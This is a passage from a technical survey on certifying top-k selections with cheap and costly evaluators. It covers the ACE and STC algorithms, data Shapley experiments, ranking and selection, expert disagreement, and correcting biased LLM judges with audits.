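Screening left about 18% of the items in doubt at either size, so STC's calls grew in proportion to the collection. Most of these items were far below the top 100. They were ambiguous because the top items had wide intervals with low lower bounds, which kept the lower end of the threshold band low. When ACE makes a costly call on a top item, it replaces the wide interval with an exact value above .5. After enough of these calls, ACE rules out thousands of ordinary items without making costly calls on them.

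Ordinary items still need a costly call only if their upper bounds are above the gap. A larger collection has more such items because more of them get high cheap scores by chance, which is why ACE's costly calls rose from 200 to 800. ACE-W gives these items extra cheap scores, which removes most of this chance error. Its costly calls stayed near 100, or about one for each member of the top 100. In the largest collection it averaged 90.7, so on average at least nine of the top 100 needed no costly call.

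These savings depend on the gap, which is 500 times the distance between neighbours in the earlier, evenly spread collection of 10,000 items. About 1,000 of those items needed a call to the costly evaluator under every method. When Oettershagen narrowed the gap in the simulation, every method needed more calls, but ACE's count rose less sharply than STC's.

The advantage of ACE-W over ACE also depends on the price of cheap calls. In the largest collection, ACE-W made an eighth as many costly calls, but its total cost was only 16% lower when a costly call was priced at 1,000 times a cheap one. Cheap calls made up 97% of that total, so a user at these prices should probably buy fewer of them. If a costly call were priced at only 20 times a cheap one, as in the audit example of Ao and colleagues, the cheap calls would cost as much as 180,000 costly ones. ACE-W would then save 40% compared with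 making a costly call on every item, whereas it would save 99.97% if cheap calls were free.

Every method found the exact top 100 in every run. Ten correct runs in a single setting are weak evidence of reliability, since a method that failed 5% of the time would still get all ten right about 60% of the time. The lack of failures across all the settings is stronger evidence, and it fits the earlier point that the intervals are conservative.

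Oettershagen's model assumes scores between 0 and 1, but the simulation's Gaussian noise can produce scores outside that range. This hardly matters for items near .5, which is five standard deviations from either end of the scale. A bigger problem is that the paper does not give the formula for the intervals used in the results. They must have been narrower than the empirical Bernstein intervals it describes, for the reason given earlier.

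### Why 91 calls do not contradict the lower bound

Oettershagen proved that every method needs a number of calls proportional to the near-tie mass m(ε_max) in the worst case. In the largest collection, m(ε_max) was about 220,000, over 2,000 times the number of calls ACE-W made.

The two results are compatible because the proof's worst case uses true values chosen to fit the intervals, whereas the simulation fixed the values first. Only a few hundred items in the simulation were close to the gap. Based on the intervals alone, many more could have been near-ties, but exact values for the top items were enough to rule out almost all of them.

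The near-tie mass also overstates the difficulty here because it depends on the widest interval in the collection. ACE-W stops scoring an item once it is settled, so many items have only six scores and keep wide intervals. When every item had 12 scores, screening left only about 53,000 items in doubt, a quarter of 220,000.

### The ten most valuable documents

The second experiment used 100 documents from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussion posts. The task was to train a nearest-neighbour classifier to tell posts about computer graphics from posts about medicine, and to find the ten documents that contributed most to its accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new document based on the most similar training documents.

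Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed measuring such contributions with the Shapley value, which is the average change in the classifier's accuracy from adding a document when the documents are added in random order. A document that tends to lower accuracy has a negative value. A document's value depends on the other documents, so it would usually be lower if the collection contained a near-copy.

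Oettershagen estimated these values from random orders, with 64 rounds per document for the cheap evaluator and 8,192 for the costly one. The experiment compared STC, ACE and ACE-W with a fourth method, TA-Certify, which makes costly calls in order of cheap average, highest first. It stops when the k-th best exact value so far is higher than the upper bound of every item it has not called on. For the eight answers, TA-Certify would make four calls, on A, B, D and C, and then stop because the third-best exact value would be .70 and E can't be above .65. STC would make five calls and ACE two. TA-Certify always makes at least k calls because it has to verify every item it returns.

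The method adapts the threshold algorithm from database research. Fagin, Lotem and Naor say in *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware* that at least three groups discovered that algorithm independently. Suppose a user wants the k images with the highest average of redness and roundness, and the database has a sorted list for each property. The algorithm reads both lists from the top and looks up each image's grade for the other property. If the last grades it read were .80 for redness and .70 for roundness, no unseen image can average more than .75, so the algorithm can stop once it has found k images that each average at least .75.

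| Method | Costly calls (mean ± standard deviation) | Saving compared with 100 calls | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STC | 83.5 ± 19.1 | 16.5% | 3.0 hours |
| TA-Certify | 66.0 ± 26.5 | 34.0% | 2.4 hours |
| ACE | 33.3 ± 9.3 | 66.7% | 1.3 hours |
| ACE-W | 29.4 ± 11.4 | 70.6% | 1.1 hours |

Screening settled only 16 or 17 of the 100 documents, compared with 82% of the items in the simulation. Most of ACE's saving came from choosing calls to the costly evaluator one at a time.

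The results do not show that ACE-W is better than ACE on this task. The difference of 3.9 calls is smaller than its standard error, which is about 5 if the runs were independent. The paper gives the number of runs as ten in one place and eight in another, but the conclusion holds for either number.

The difference should be small, because ACE-W takes cheap rounds from settled documents and few documents were settled. On average, 76.9 documents remained ambiguous. Even if all the others had stopped at the minimum of 16 rounds, the ambiguous ones would have had about 78 rounds each instead of 64, which narrows their intervals by only 10%.

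### What the cheap rounds cost

All 6,400 rounds of the cheap phase together cost less than one costly call, so ACE's total cost equaled about 34 costly calls.

This lopsided split suggests that the cheap phase was too short. Four times as many cheap rounds would have added the equivalent of 2.3 costly calls and halved the width of the intervals. If ACE's costly calls fell in proportion to that width, they would drop from 33 to about 17, and the total cost would fall from the equivalent of 34 costly calls to about 20. On the same assumption, the total cost is lowest, at about 18, with around eight times as many cheap rounds. The true saving could differ, because with only 100 documents the number of costly calls depends on a few values near the boundary.

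This accounting assumes that the rounds were separate for each document. The running times support that, since they average 131 to 137 seconds per call to the costly evaluator for all four methods.

However, documents can share rounds. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, describe the standard method, in which each random order gives a contribution for every document. Adding 100 documents one at a time takes 100 accuracy measurements and gives 100 contributions. A separate round for one document takes two measurements, one before it joins and one after, and gives one contribution. Sharing therefore halves the number of measurements per contribution, so valuing all 100 documents with 8,192 shared orders would take as many measurements as 50 separate costly calls.

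STC and TA-Certify require more work than this baseline of 50 for valuing everything. Relative to the baseline, ACE saves about 32% and ACE-W about 40%, rather than the 67% and 71% in the table. This shortcut is specific to Shapley values and wouldn't help an expert scoring contracts, because reading one contract reveals nothing about the score of the next.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers also allow a much larger shortcut, which is to compute the Shapley values exactly. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024) shows how to do this for the accuracy of a two-class classifier, in time proportional to n². With 100 documents and five equally weighted neighbours, this takes on the order of 250,000 basic steps per validation document. A user could probably have found all 100 exact values in much less time than the hour ACE-W took. Oettershagen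 describes exact Shapley values as too slow to compute, which is true for most other models. The experiment is still a useful test of the algorithms, but they are of practical value mainly for models without such a shortcut.

### The costly score was also an estimate

Exact values could also have been used to check the costly evaluator, whose scores Oettershagen treated as the truth. Jia and colleagues bound the error with Hoeffding's radius, corrected to hold for all the documents at once and multiplied by the range of possible contributions. A document could in principle change the accuracy by anything from −1 to 1, so the range is 2. With δ = .05, the bound is .51 for 64 orders and .045 for 8,192. But the values of all 100 documents add up to the classifier's total gain in accuracy, which is at most 1, so the average document is worth no more than .01. The worst-case formula therefore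 can't establish a top ten even from the costly scores.

The real errors must be much smaller, because a single document rarely changes many predictions. They can still matter at the boundary, where the tenth and eleventh documents may differ by a small fraction of .01.

Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, tested how stable such estimates are by running the sampling twice on the same data, with 3,000 random orders each time, and comparing the top 10% of training points. The two runs disagreed on 11% of these top points with 150 training points and on 62% with 100,000. The percentages do not carry over directly, because the task was to predict numbers rather than classes. Oettershagen's costly evaluator also used more rounds on a smaller collection, which should make its scores more stable. Even so, 11% of the top 15 is between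 one and two points, and replacing one point is enough to change the top-k set.

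## What if near-ties do not matter, or the costly evaluator is noisy?

In the eight-answer example, the cheap averages put D (.66) in the top three instead of C (.70), a loss of .04. A user who doesn't mind a loss of that size can relax the guarantee and require only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no excluded item beats a returned one by more than a tolerance α.

*Efficient Selection of Multiple Bandit Arms* (Kalyanakrishnan and Stone, 2010) extended an earlier tolerance for finding one good item to finding k of them, and LUCB later used the same definition. This definition is weaker than the one above because it requires only that every returned item be worth at least t* − α. The set B, C, D meets it with α = .04, since even D is only .04 below the threshold of .70. But this set leaves out A, the best answer, which beats D by .26. The guarantee used here would allow this set only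 if α were at least .26.

### The indifference zone

The idea of a tolerance comes from ranking and selection, a branch of statistics that deals with choosing the best of several systems from noisy trials. In 1954 Robert Bechhofer proposed that experimenters should first decide on the smallest difference worth detecting, which is α here. Kim and Nelson (2003), in *Selecting the Best System*, describe his procedure for normally distributed results with a known standard deviation σ. The experimenter runs each system

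N = 2h²σ²/α²

times, rounded up, and chooses the one with the highest average. The constant h depends on δ and the number of systems. If the best system leads the next by at least α, the choice is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Puri and Puri (1969) gave large-sample methods for the same kind of problem when the aim is to find the best k systems in no particular order.

If the lead is smaller than α, the values are in the "indifference zone", where the experimenter supposedly doesn't care which of the close systems wins. The guarantee doesn't cover this case. *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures* (Eckman and Henderson, 2018) shows why that matters with a deliberately odd procedure. It chooses the system with the highest average if it is clearly ahead, and otherwise picks at random from all the systems except the top two. This procedure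 satisfies Bechhofer's guarantee, yet it can return a very poor system when the two best are close.

Users rarely know whether the best system leads by α, and with many systems it probably doesn't. Eckman and Henderson therefore recommend guaranteeing that, whatever the systems' true values are, the chosen system is within α of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Kim and Nelson show that Bechhofer's procedure meets this stronger guarantee without extra runs. Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, had already found that Bechhofer's claim could be strengthened without lowering the confidence level.

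*Simple Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System* (Nelson, Swann and colleagues, 2001) later added screening to handle large numbers of systems. It uses part of δ to remove the clearly inferior systems and the rest to choose among the survivors. Kim and Nelson applied this method to five inventory policies, with a tolerance of $1,000 a month. Ten runs of each policy were enough to remove three. The other two, whose true costs were $112,742 and $114,176 a month, took 558 of the 588 runs. A procedure that checked the results after every run needed 232 runs. STC has the same two stages, but its second stage uses an exact evaluator.

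### What the cheap scores already guarantee

Suppose the user returns the k items with the highest upper bounds and makes no costly calls. If all the intervals are valid, any returned item x and any excluded item y satisfy

v(y) ≤ U(y) ≤ U(x) ≤ v(x) + 2ε_max.

Screening alone therefore meets the relaxed guarantee with α = 2ε_max, and costly calls are useful only for accuracy finer than that.

For the eight answers, 2ε_max is .20, but the intervals give a tighter bound on the shortfall. The returned set is A, B and D. Its weakest member, D, is worth at least .61, and the strongest excluded answer, C, is worth at most .76, so the shortfall can't exceed .15. A user with α = .15 therefore needs no costly calls. The actual shortfall is .04.

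To use a smaller tolerance, the user can run ACE and stop when U(j) − L(i) is at most α, where i and j are the critical pair. With α = .10, one call is enough. If that call shows D is worth .66, ACE returns A, B and C, since C is worth at least .56. With α = .05, ACE needs the same two calls as for the exact set.

In larger collections, the number of calls falls gradually as the tolerance α grows. For the 10,000 evenly spread values with intervals of radius .05, certifying the exact set takes about 1,000 calls. With a tolerance of α, only items whose intervals cover a whole stretch of length α at the boundary need a call. There are about 10,000 × (.10 − α) such items, which gives 500 calls for α = .05 and none for α = .10. The smallest tolerance that requires no calls can be too large to be useful. With twelve Gaussian scores per item and σ = .1, it is .29 for a collection of this size.

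Kalyanakrishnan and Stone analysed the simplest plan that uses only cheap scores, which is to score every item (2/α²)·ln(n/δ) times and return the k items with the highest averages. For eight answers with α = .15 and δ = .05, that is 452 scores each if the user knows only that scores lie between 0 and 1. The stronger guarantee used here takes 513, because it requires each item's average to be neither too high nor too low. Their more elaborate method, which repeatedly discards the worse half of the items, replaces n in the logarithm with k, but its constants are so large that with n = 10,000 and k = 100 the first round alone would take 12 times as many scores as the simple plan.

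### When experts disagree

So far one costly call has revealed an item's exact value. If experts disagree, v(x) has to mean the average score that all qualified experts would give, and each call returns one expert's score. The user then splits δ into δ_cheap + δ_costly and builds intervals from the experts' scores in the same way as from the judge's.

Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, calculated how many reviewers the US National Institutes of Health would need to estimate a grant application's average score precisely. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 5, and the paper assumed a standard deviation of 1 between them, based on an experiment in which students rated film proposals. Estimating the average to within 1 point with 95% confidence takes four reviewers, to within .1 takes 384, and to within .01 takes almost 40,000. Differences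 as small as .01 could decide which applications received money.

A standard deviation of 1 on that scale corresponds to .25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table applies this value to the eight answers and divides δ = .05 equally between the two evaluators. With half of δ, the cheap evaluator needs 13 scores per answer instead of 12 to keep its intervals at a radius of .10. The experts' half covers the four answers still in doubt (B, C, D and E), though readings of C and D are enough here.

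| Tolerance α | Calls with an exact expert | Readings with experts who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| .15 | 0 | 0 |
| .10 | 1 | 578 |
| .05 | 2 | 2,308 |
| 0 (exact set) | 2 | about 14,400 |

For a positive tolerance, C and D each need an expert interval of radius α/2, so that whichever has the higher average can't be more than α behind the other. For the exact set, the radius has to be .01, a quarter of the gap between them. The number of readings per answer is then

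N = 32s² · ln(2/δₓ) / gap²,

where s is the standard deviation between experts and δₓ is each answer's share of δ_costly. A user who checks along the way with anytime-valid intervals could often stop sooner, but the dependence on the gap remains. If C led D by .02 instead of .04, the total would rise to about 57,700 readings. If they were equal, no number of readings would be enough.

Having the same experts read both answers reduces the number of readings needed, because a strict expert marks both down and the strictness cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Kim and Nelson describe the equivalent technique in simulation, where every system gets the same random numbers. If shared strictness accounted for half the variance, comparing C and D this way would take half as many readings.

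Screening, however, leaves the experts with the items they agree on least. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, measured agreement by the intra-class correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores due to differences between proposals. The correlation was .82 to .85 when panels scored all the proposals in a funding round, but .31 to .50 in a fellowship scheme where panels scored only the middle group. They attribute part of the difference to the absence of very good and very bad proposals. A team that checks its experts' agreement on a random sample could therefore overestimate how reliable they are near the threshold.

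This unreliability affects real selections. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis that repeatedly redrew the reviewers of 2,705 grant applications. Of the 620 funded applications, 59% would have missed out in some of the draws. Discussion among reviewers may not help. In a Finnish study that Wang also cites, two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, found that five reviewers per application was a practical optimum for a fellowship competition. Five reviewers strike a reasonable balance between cost and consistency, but they are far too few to certify a near-tie.

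### Reporting a boundary that is still in doubt

If the user can't run enough costly evaluations to settle the boundary, one option is to return k items and state the tolerance that the intervals support, U(j) − L(i). For the eight answers, the user would return A, B and D and state that none of them is more than .15 worse than any excluded answer. This suits someone who needs exactly three answers and knows what .15 means on their scale, but it doesn't show which of the three is doubtful. Eckman and Henderson note that a guarantee of this kind puts no limit on the loss in the runs where it fails.

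Another option is to name the undecided items: A is in, F, G and H are out, and two of B, C, D and E belong in the remaining places. The Swiss National Science Foundation's method does this by funding the clear winners, rejecting the clear losers and, if needed, holding a lottery for the rest. Heyard and colleagues applied it to five fellowship panels. In medicine, five proposals won outright and four competed for two places, while three other panels needed no lottery. The undecided groups were small partly because the foundation chose 50% intervals, for political reasons. Its outright wins and losses are therefore much less certain than those based on jointly valid 95% intervals.

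A lottery that draws two of B, C, D and E with equal chances would pick E and leave out B a third of the time, even though B's whole interval lies above E's. The method in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) rules out such results. It chooses the probabilities that maximise the expected number of true top-k items in the worst case the intervals allow. For example, if two items with overlapping intervals compete for one place, any fixed choice could be wrong, but a coin toss picks the better item half the time.

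The user can also let the size of the set vary. In 1956 Shanti Gupta proposed returning every system that might be the best, so that the returned set contains the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The top-k version returns everything that screening has not ruled out, which is A to E in the example. This suits a legal search, where missing a document is worse than reading a few extra. But for the evenly spread collection of 10,000, the set would contain about 1,000 more items than k. A user who cares more about keeping out wrong items can return only those that are certainly in the top k, which is just A in the example.

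### When exactness is worth paying for

A tolerance makes sense when the benefit depends on the total value of the selected items, as it usually does when choosing documents to read or candidates for another round of testing. A, B and D are worth 2.39 together, compared with 2.43 for the true top three, so two expert readings would improve the result by less than 2%.

Exactness matters more when being selected is itself the benefit. If a competition promises prizes to the three best entries, the person who entered C loses a prize over a difference of .04. The organisers can't award five prizes, and naming an undecided group only postpones their decision. Two calls to an exact evaluator would be well worth making. But if the experts disagree as much as in the table, the organisers can't realistically establish who came third, so they need to announce a rule for close cases in advance.

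Research funders face this problem, and the little evidence available suggests that exactly where they set the cutoff matters less than applicants might think. Wang describes a period when extra government money let the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that had missed its cutoff, alongside 458 that had met it. The two groups did not clearly differ in citation impact per dollar, although the comparison was too weak to prove them equivalent.

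The last places can also be filled without a lottery. Goldberg and colleagues prove that, if the user trusts a full probability model of the scores, some fixed choice does at least as well on average as a random one. Under such a model, the average scores contain information that an equal-chance draw does not use. Wang tested this on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Papers chosen by their mean review score later ranked higher in citations than papers drawn at random. However, the random draw included clearly weak papers, so the advantage would probably be smaller within a narrow undecided group.

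## What goes wrong when the cheap evaluator is biased?

The basic model assumes that an item's cheap scores average to its true value, v(x). Suppose instead that they average to v(x) + b(x), where the bias b(x) can differ from item to item. Repeated calls then shrink the interval around v(x) + b(x). Because the radius ε covers only random error, with enough calls the interval excludes the true value of every item with nonzero bias.

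In the eight-answer example, suppose each cheap average equals the judge's expected score for that answer. The expected score is then .66 for C and .71 for D, and the judge's bias is at most .05 on every answer. The table shows what happens as the user collects more scores, if the noise is Gaussian with σ = .1 and each average stays close to the expected score.

| Cheap scores per answer | Radius ε | C's interval (true value .70) | D's interval (true value .66) | Costly calls by ACE | Returned set |
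|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | .10 | [.56, .76] | [.61, .81] | 2 | A, B, C |
| 47 | .05 | [.61, .71] | [.66, .76] | 2 | A, B, C |
| 1,150 | .01 | [.65, .67] | [.70, .72] | 0 | A, B, D |

With few scores, the intervals overlap, so the expert reads C and D and puts them in the right order. An unbiased judge could order C and D correctly without the expert, using 1,150 scores each. With this biased judge, the same number of scores would make ACE stop without consulting the expert and return the wrong set in almost every run, although the user allowed at most one wrong set in twenty.

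A judge that always gives an item the same score reaches this state after one call, and many judges come close. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. One model gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the questions, and the other did so on 10. On average, 11 votes were enough for the majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. More votes would not show whether the judge's preference is correct.

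### A known limit on the bias

If the user knows that no item's bias exceeds ζ, they can make the intervals jointly valid again by widening every radius from ε to ε + ζ, as the bandit methods for biased evaluators do. The proofs for STC and ACE need the intervals only to be jointly valid, so they still hold, and the ambiguous set contains at most m(4(ε + ζ)) items.

With ζ = .05 and twelve scores, the intervals in the example have a radius of .15. F's interval now reaches .62, which is inside the threshold band, so the number of ambiguous answers rises from five to six. Under the sharper test for items at the top, the number rises from four to six, because A also becomes ambiguous. ACE needs three calls to the costly evaluator instead of two.

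No number of cheap calls reduces ζ, so the bound cannot fall below m(4ζ). In the example, C and D would always stay in doubt, because their intervals approach [.61, .71] and [.66, .76], which overlap. For the collection of 10,000 evenly spread values, a ζ of .05 keeps the bound at 4,000 or more, and any method would have to make about 1,000 costly calls. The bias also makes extra cheap scores less useful. Going from 103 to 413 scores per item halves ε from .05 to .025 but reduces the total radius only from .10 to .075.

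An error that all items share leaves the judge's order intact, but it can still make ACE return the wrong set, because ACE compares the judge's intervals with exact values. Suppose the judge underrates every answer by exactly .20 and the radius is .05. If ACE first calls the costly evaluator on D, it gets an exact value of .66, which lies above C's interval of [.45, .55]. ACE then stops and returns A, B and D, even though C's true value is .70.

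### How biased are real judges?

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. It added an irrelevant feature that favored the worse answer, such as citations, a confident tone or a note that most people preferred it. The share of a judge's correct verdicts that then became wrong ranged from 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically for judging. Part of the 10% is probably instability, because Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. For Prometheus the numbers were 1,251 and 352, a clear sign of bias. Accuracy on the original pairs was a poor guide to this share, since two judges with about 83% accuracy had shares of 11% and 23%.

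Zhou and colleagues distinguish such tastes from mistakes, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36. The distinction hardly matters for certifying a top-k set, because averaging also fails to remove a mistake that the judge repeats on every call.

A judge's consistency is no better a guide to its bias than its accuracy is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of .992 out of 1, but the rate at which it chose the answer shown first was 19 percentage points away from an even split. A user can cancel this particular bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

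The same study found that bias toward long answers had almost disappeared. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below .011 for every judge, though Norman and colleagues tried only one prompt. Length may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with identical content, one of them elaborated with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information. The model chose the elaborated answer every time but marked down answers padded with obvious filler, so it was biased toward the appearance of substance.

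None of these results gives a value for ζ, because they are counts of changed verdicts and ζ is an upper bound on the error in any item's score.

### Why comparisons cannot separate quality from taste

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a user could estimate a judge's bias toward elaboration and subtract it. They built pools of 30 short texts about the Moon, each made of six statements from a bank of true and false ones. A text's quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, and exactly five texts in each pool were fully correct. About half the texts, chosen without regard to quality, had the empty elaborations. Fifteen judges compared the texts in pairs, in both orders, and the task was to find the best five.

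A standard model of such comparisons gives the probability that the judge prefers text a, shown first, to text b as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with

z = (qₐ − q_b) + c · (xₐ − x_b) + κ.

Here q is a text's quality, x is 1 for an elaborated text and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias toward elaborated texts, and κ is its bias toward whichever text comes first. Adding .5 to the quality of every elaborated text and subtracting .5 from c leaves every z, and therefore the probability of every verdict, unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine only the sum q + c·x and can't separate quality from the bias toward elaboration. They do determine κ, because the same pair appears in both orders.

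More data does not help identify c. Xu and colleagues checked 48 pools, the largest with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. In every pool, a different value of c fitted the verdicts exactly as well once they had adjusted the qualities to match.

Their correction therefore needs an assumption from outside the data, namely that quality and elaboration are unrelated. The Moon pools were designed to make this true. The table shows the average share of the true top five that each judge's verdicts recovered.

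| Judge | Pools | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | .50 | .82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | .64 | .86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | .60 | .87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | .80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | .56 | .76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | .86 | .92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | .93 | .87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | .12 | .08 |
| Seven stronger judges | 1 to 3 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |

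The correction raised the share of the top five texts found by between .20 and .32 for the first five judges, all of them cheap. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant, because the others had too few pools. Without the correction, these judges' results stopped improving even with more comparisons, because they were converging on the wrong set. Repeating the same question would not have helped much either, since GPT-4o-mini changed only 8% of its verdicts even at a setting that adds randomness. The corrected results are still far from a certificate, since Llama's share of .82 means it missed about one of the five texts in a typical pool.

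The seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, needed no correction. Newer judges, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, would probably do as well on this task. But the pools test a single taste on simple facts. On data-analysis reports, recent judges still produced a ranking quite different from that of human voters.

### When the correction does harm

If better answers are also more elaborate, the correction subtracts part of the score that reflects real quality. This happened when Xu and colleagues corrected for length on two existing datasets. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and the correction lowered the share of top summaries found from .52 to .43. On Nectar, which has seven ranked answers per prompt, it lowered the share from .58 to .52. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between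 quality and elaboration passed a threshold between .22 and .60, which depended mainly on the strength of the judge's bias and the number of items. The correction also lowered the result from .86 to .79 for a simulated judge with no bias toward elaboration.

One way to determine c from the data is to write each answer in two versions, one terse and one elaborated. When the judge compares two versions of the same answer, the quality terms cancel and the verdict depends only on taste and position. This works for generated text, which is easy to rewrite, but a legal reviewer can't produce a second version of each contract. The user also has to know which taste to look for.

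The other way is to check the correction against a few trusted comparisons. The user turns the correction on only if the corrected ranking agrees with those comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. Xu and colleagues simulated this check on 60 pools where the correction would have done harm, drawing 100 sets of trusted comparisons for each pool. With five comparisons, the check wrongly turned the correction on in 2 of 6,000 trials. With ten or more it never did, although a sample of 60 pools can't rule out a failure rate of up to 6%.

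The check often leaves a useful correction off. Where the correction would have helped, the check turned it on 34% of the time with ten trusted comparisons and 59% with forty. With forty, the average share of the top five found was 76%, compared with 61% for no correction and 85% for always correcting. Forty comparisons also cost about ten times as much as judging one pool with the cheap evaluator, so they are worthwhile mainly when the user can apply the decision to many similar pools.

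Numerical grades have a similar problem. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia et al., 2025) studies judges that grade many answers from each of several AI systems. With only two grades, right and wrong, unlimited data is enough to recover the true order of the systems, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for all of them and is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. With three or more grades, even unlimited data may not be enough.

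Suppose a judge gives system P the grades 1, 2 and 3 for 20%, 40% and 40% of its answers, and system Q the same grades for 35%, 15% and 50%. P's average is 2.20 and Q's is 2.15, so P is better if the judge is accurate. But if the judge gives a 3 to half of the answers that deserve a 2, P's true average is 1.80 and Q's is 2.00, so Q is better. The judge's grades are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the grades alone which system is better.

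### Can a sample of costly calls reveal the limit?

Suppose the user makes costly calls on s of the n items, chosen at random, and sets ζ to the largest difference between the exact values and the judge's settled opinions. This ζ covers every item only if the sample includes the item with the largest error in the whole collection, which has probability s/n. (According to RDocumentation, the same formula gives the chance that the largest of s observations exceeds all of the next n − s.) To cover every item with 95% probability, the user has to make costly calls on 95% of the collection, which is 9,500 calls for 10,000 items. The eight answers would need all eight calls, since seven would give only 87.5%.

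Using the sample more cleverly can't avoid this. Suppose the judge is exactly right about every item except one. Unless the sample includes that item, every observed error is zero, and the data look the same as they would for a perfect judge.

The earlier argument about randomised methods also applies when the user wants only to certify the top k, without covering every error. However accurate the judge seems, it could be wrong about a single skipped item, and that item could really be the best in the collection (or the worst, if it seemed to belong in the top k). With δ = .05, a method must therefore call the costly evaluator on each item in at least 90% of its runs. Without any assumption about bias, even a perfect judge can save the user no more than a tenth of the costly calls.

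The user therefore has to assume something about the errors or accept a weaker guarantee. Suppose the errors on 300 items checked with the costly evaluator appear to follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of .02. If the whole collection follows that curve, a ζ of about .09 covers all 10,000 items with 95% probability. But if the judge makes a large error on one item in a thousand, there is a 74% chance that the 300 include none of those items. The assumption would then be wrong for about ten items in the collection, and the sample would not show it. Correcting the judge with audits during the search also requires an assumption, because auditing one item gives no information about the others unless their errors are related.

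### Covering one item or all of them

Conformal prediction gives a valid interval without assuming anything about the size or shape of the errors, but its guarantee covers only one item at a time. Suppose the user draws 20 random items, calls the costly evaluator on 19 of them, and uses the largest error as the radius for the twentieth. Each of the 20 items is equally likely to have the largest error, so the twentieth item's error exceeds the radius with probability 1/20. Nineteen calls are therefore enough for 95% coverage, however large the collection is. With more calls, the user can set the radius below the largest error, for example at the 95th smallest of 99.

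Researchers have applied this method to LLM judges. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds intervals from a single run of a judge, aiming to cover 90% of the human ratings. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) does something similar for several judges and notes that the guarantee requires the calibration and test items to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Such intervals can show that a particular score is unreliable, but they are not enough for a top-k set, which needs all the intervals to hold at once. The guarantee also doesn't apply to an item that the user picks for its high score, since the judge is more likely to have overrated that item than a random one.

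Applying the Bonferroni correction to conformal intervals runs into the same limit. Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2024), in *Batch Predictive Inference*, point out that the corrected intervals are useless unless the number of labelled items exceeds the number of unlabelled ones divided by the permitted error. For a collection of 10,000 and an error of 5%, that takes 9,524 calls to the costly evaluator. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification*, improve on Bonferroni by considering the items together. In one example, their method reduced the plausible readings of a five-digit postal code from eight to six. It rules out combinations in which several items are unusual at once, but with few labels it can't rule out a large error on just one item.

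A guarantee about most of the items lies between these extremes, and Lee and colleagues develop methods for it. The table shows how many calls to the costly evaluator a collection of 10,000 items needs when the limit is the largest observed error.

| What the limit covers with 95% probability | Costly calls |
|---|---|
| One further random item | 19 |
| At least 90% of the items | 29 |
| At least 99% of the items | about 290 |
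| At least 99.9% of the items | about 2,380 |
| Every item | 9,500 |

Covering 99% of the items is feasible and may be enough for a user choosing documents to read. However, up to 100 items can still have errors beyond the limit, and the judge could have wrongly ruled any of them out of the top k.

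## How can costly labels correct a biased judge during the search?

A sample of costly calls is more useful when each item's value is an average over many cases, as when comparing AI systems. The user then needs to know only the judge's average error on each system, which a random sample of cases can estimate. When the items are individual answers or documents, a sample can't bound the judge's error on every one.

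Ao and colleagues use this fact to find the best of several customer-service systems. Each time a system handles a case, an LLM judge scores the result. The user can then pay for an audit, in which an expert scores the same result. If F is the judge's score for a case and Y is the expert's, then

value of a system = average of F + average of (Y − F).

The judge supplies the first average cheaply, but only audits can reveal the second.

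### Why the judge's scores are not enough

If the judge's bias can differ between systems, its scores alone may be consistent with either ranking, as the earlier example with three grades showed. Ao and colleagues prove that no method can then be reliable without audits. Suppose the judge gives a 1 to half of each system's results and a 0 to the rest, but the expert would give one system an average of .6 and the other .4. Swapping the expert's scores would leave the judge's scores unchanged, so a method without audits must choose the wrong system at least half the time in one of the two situations, however many cases it runs.

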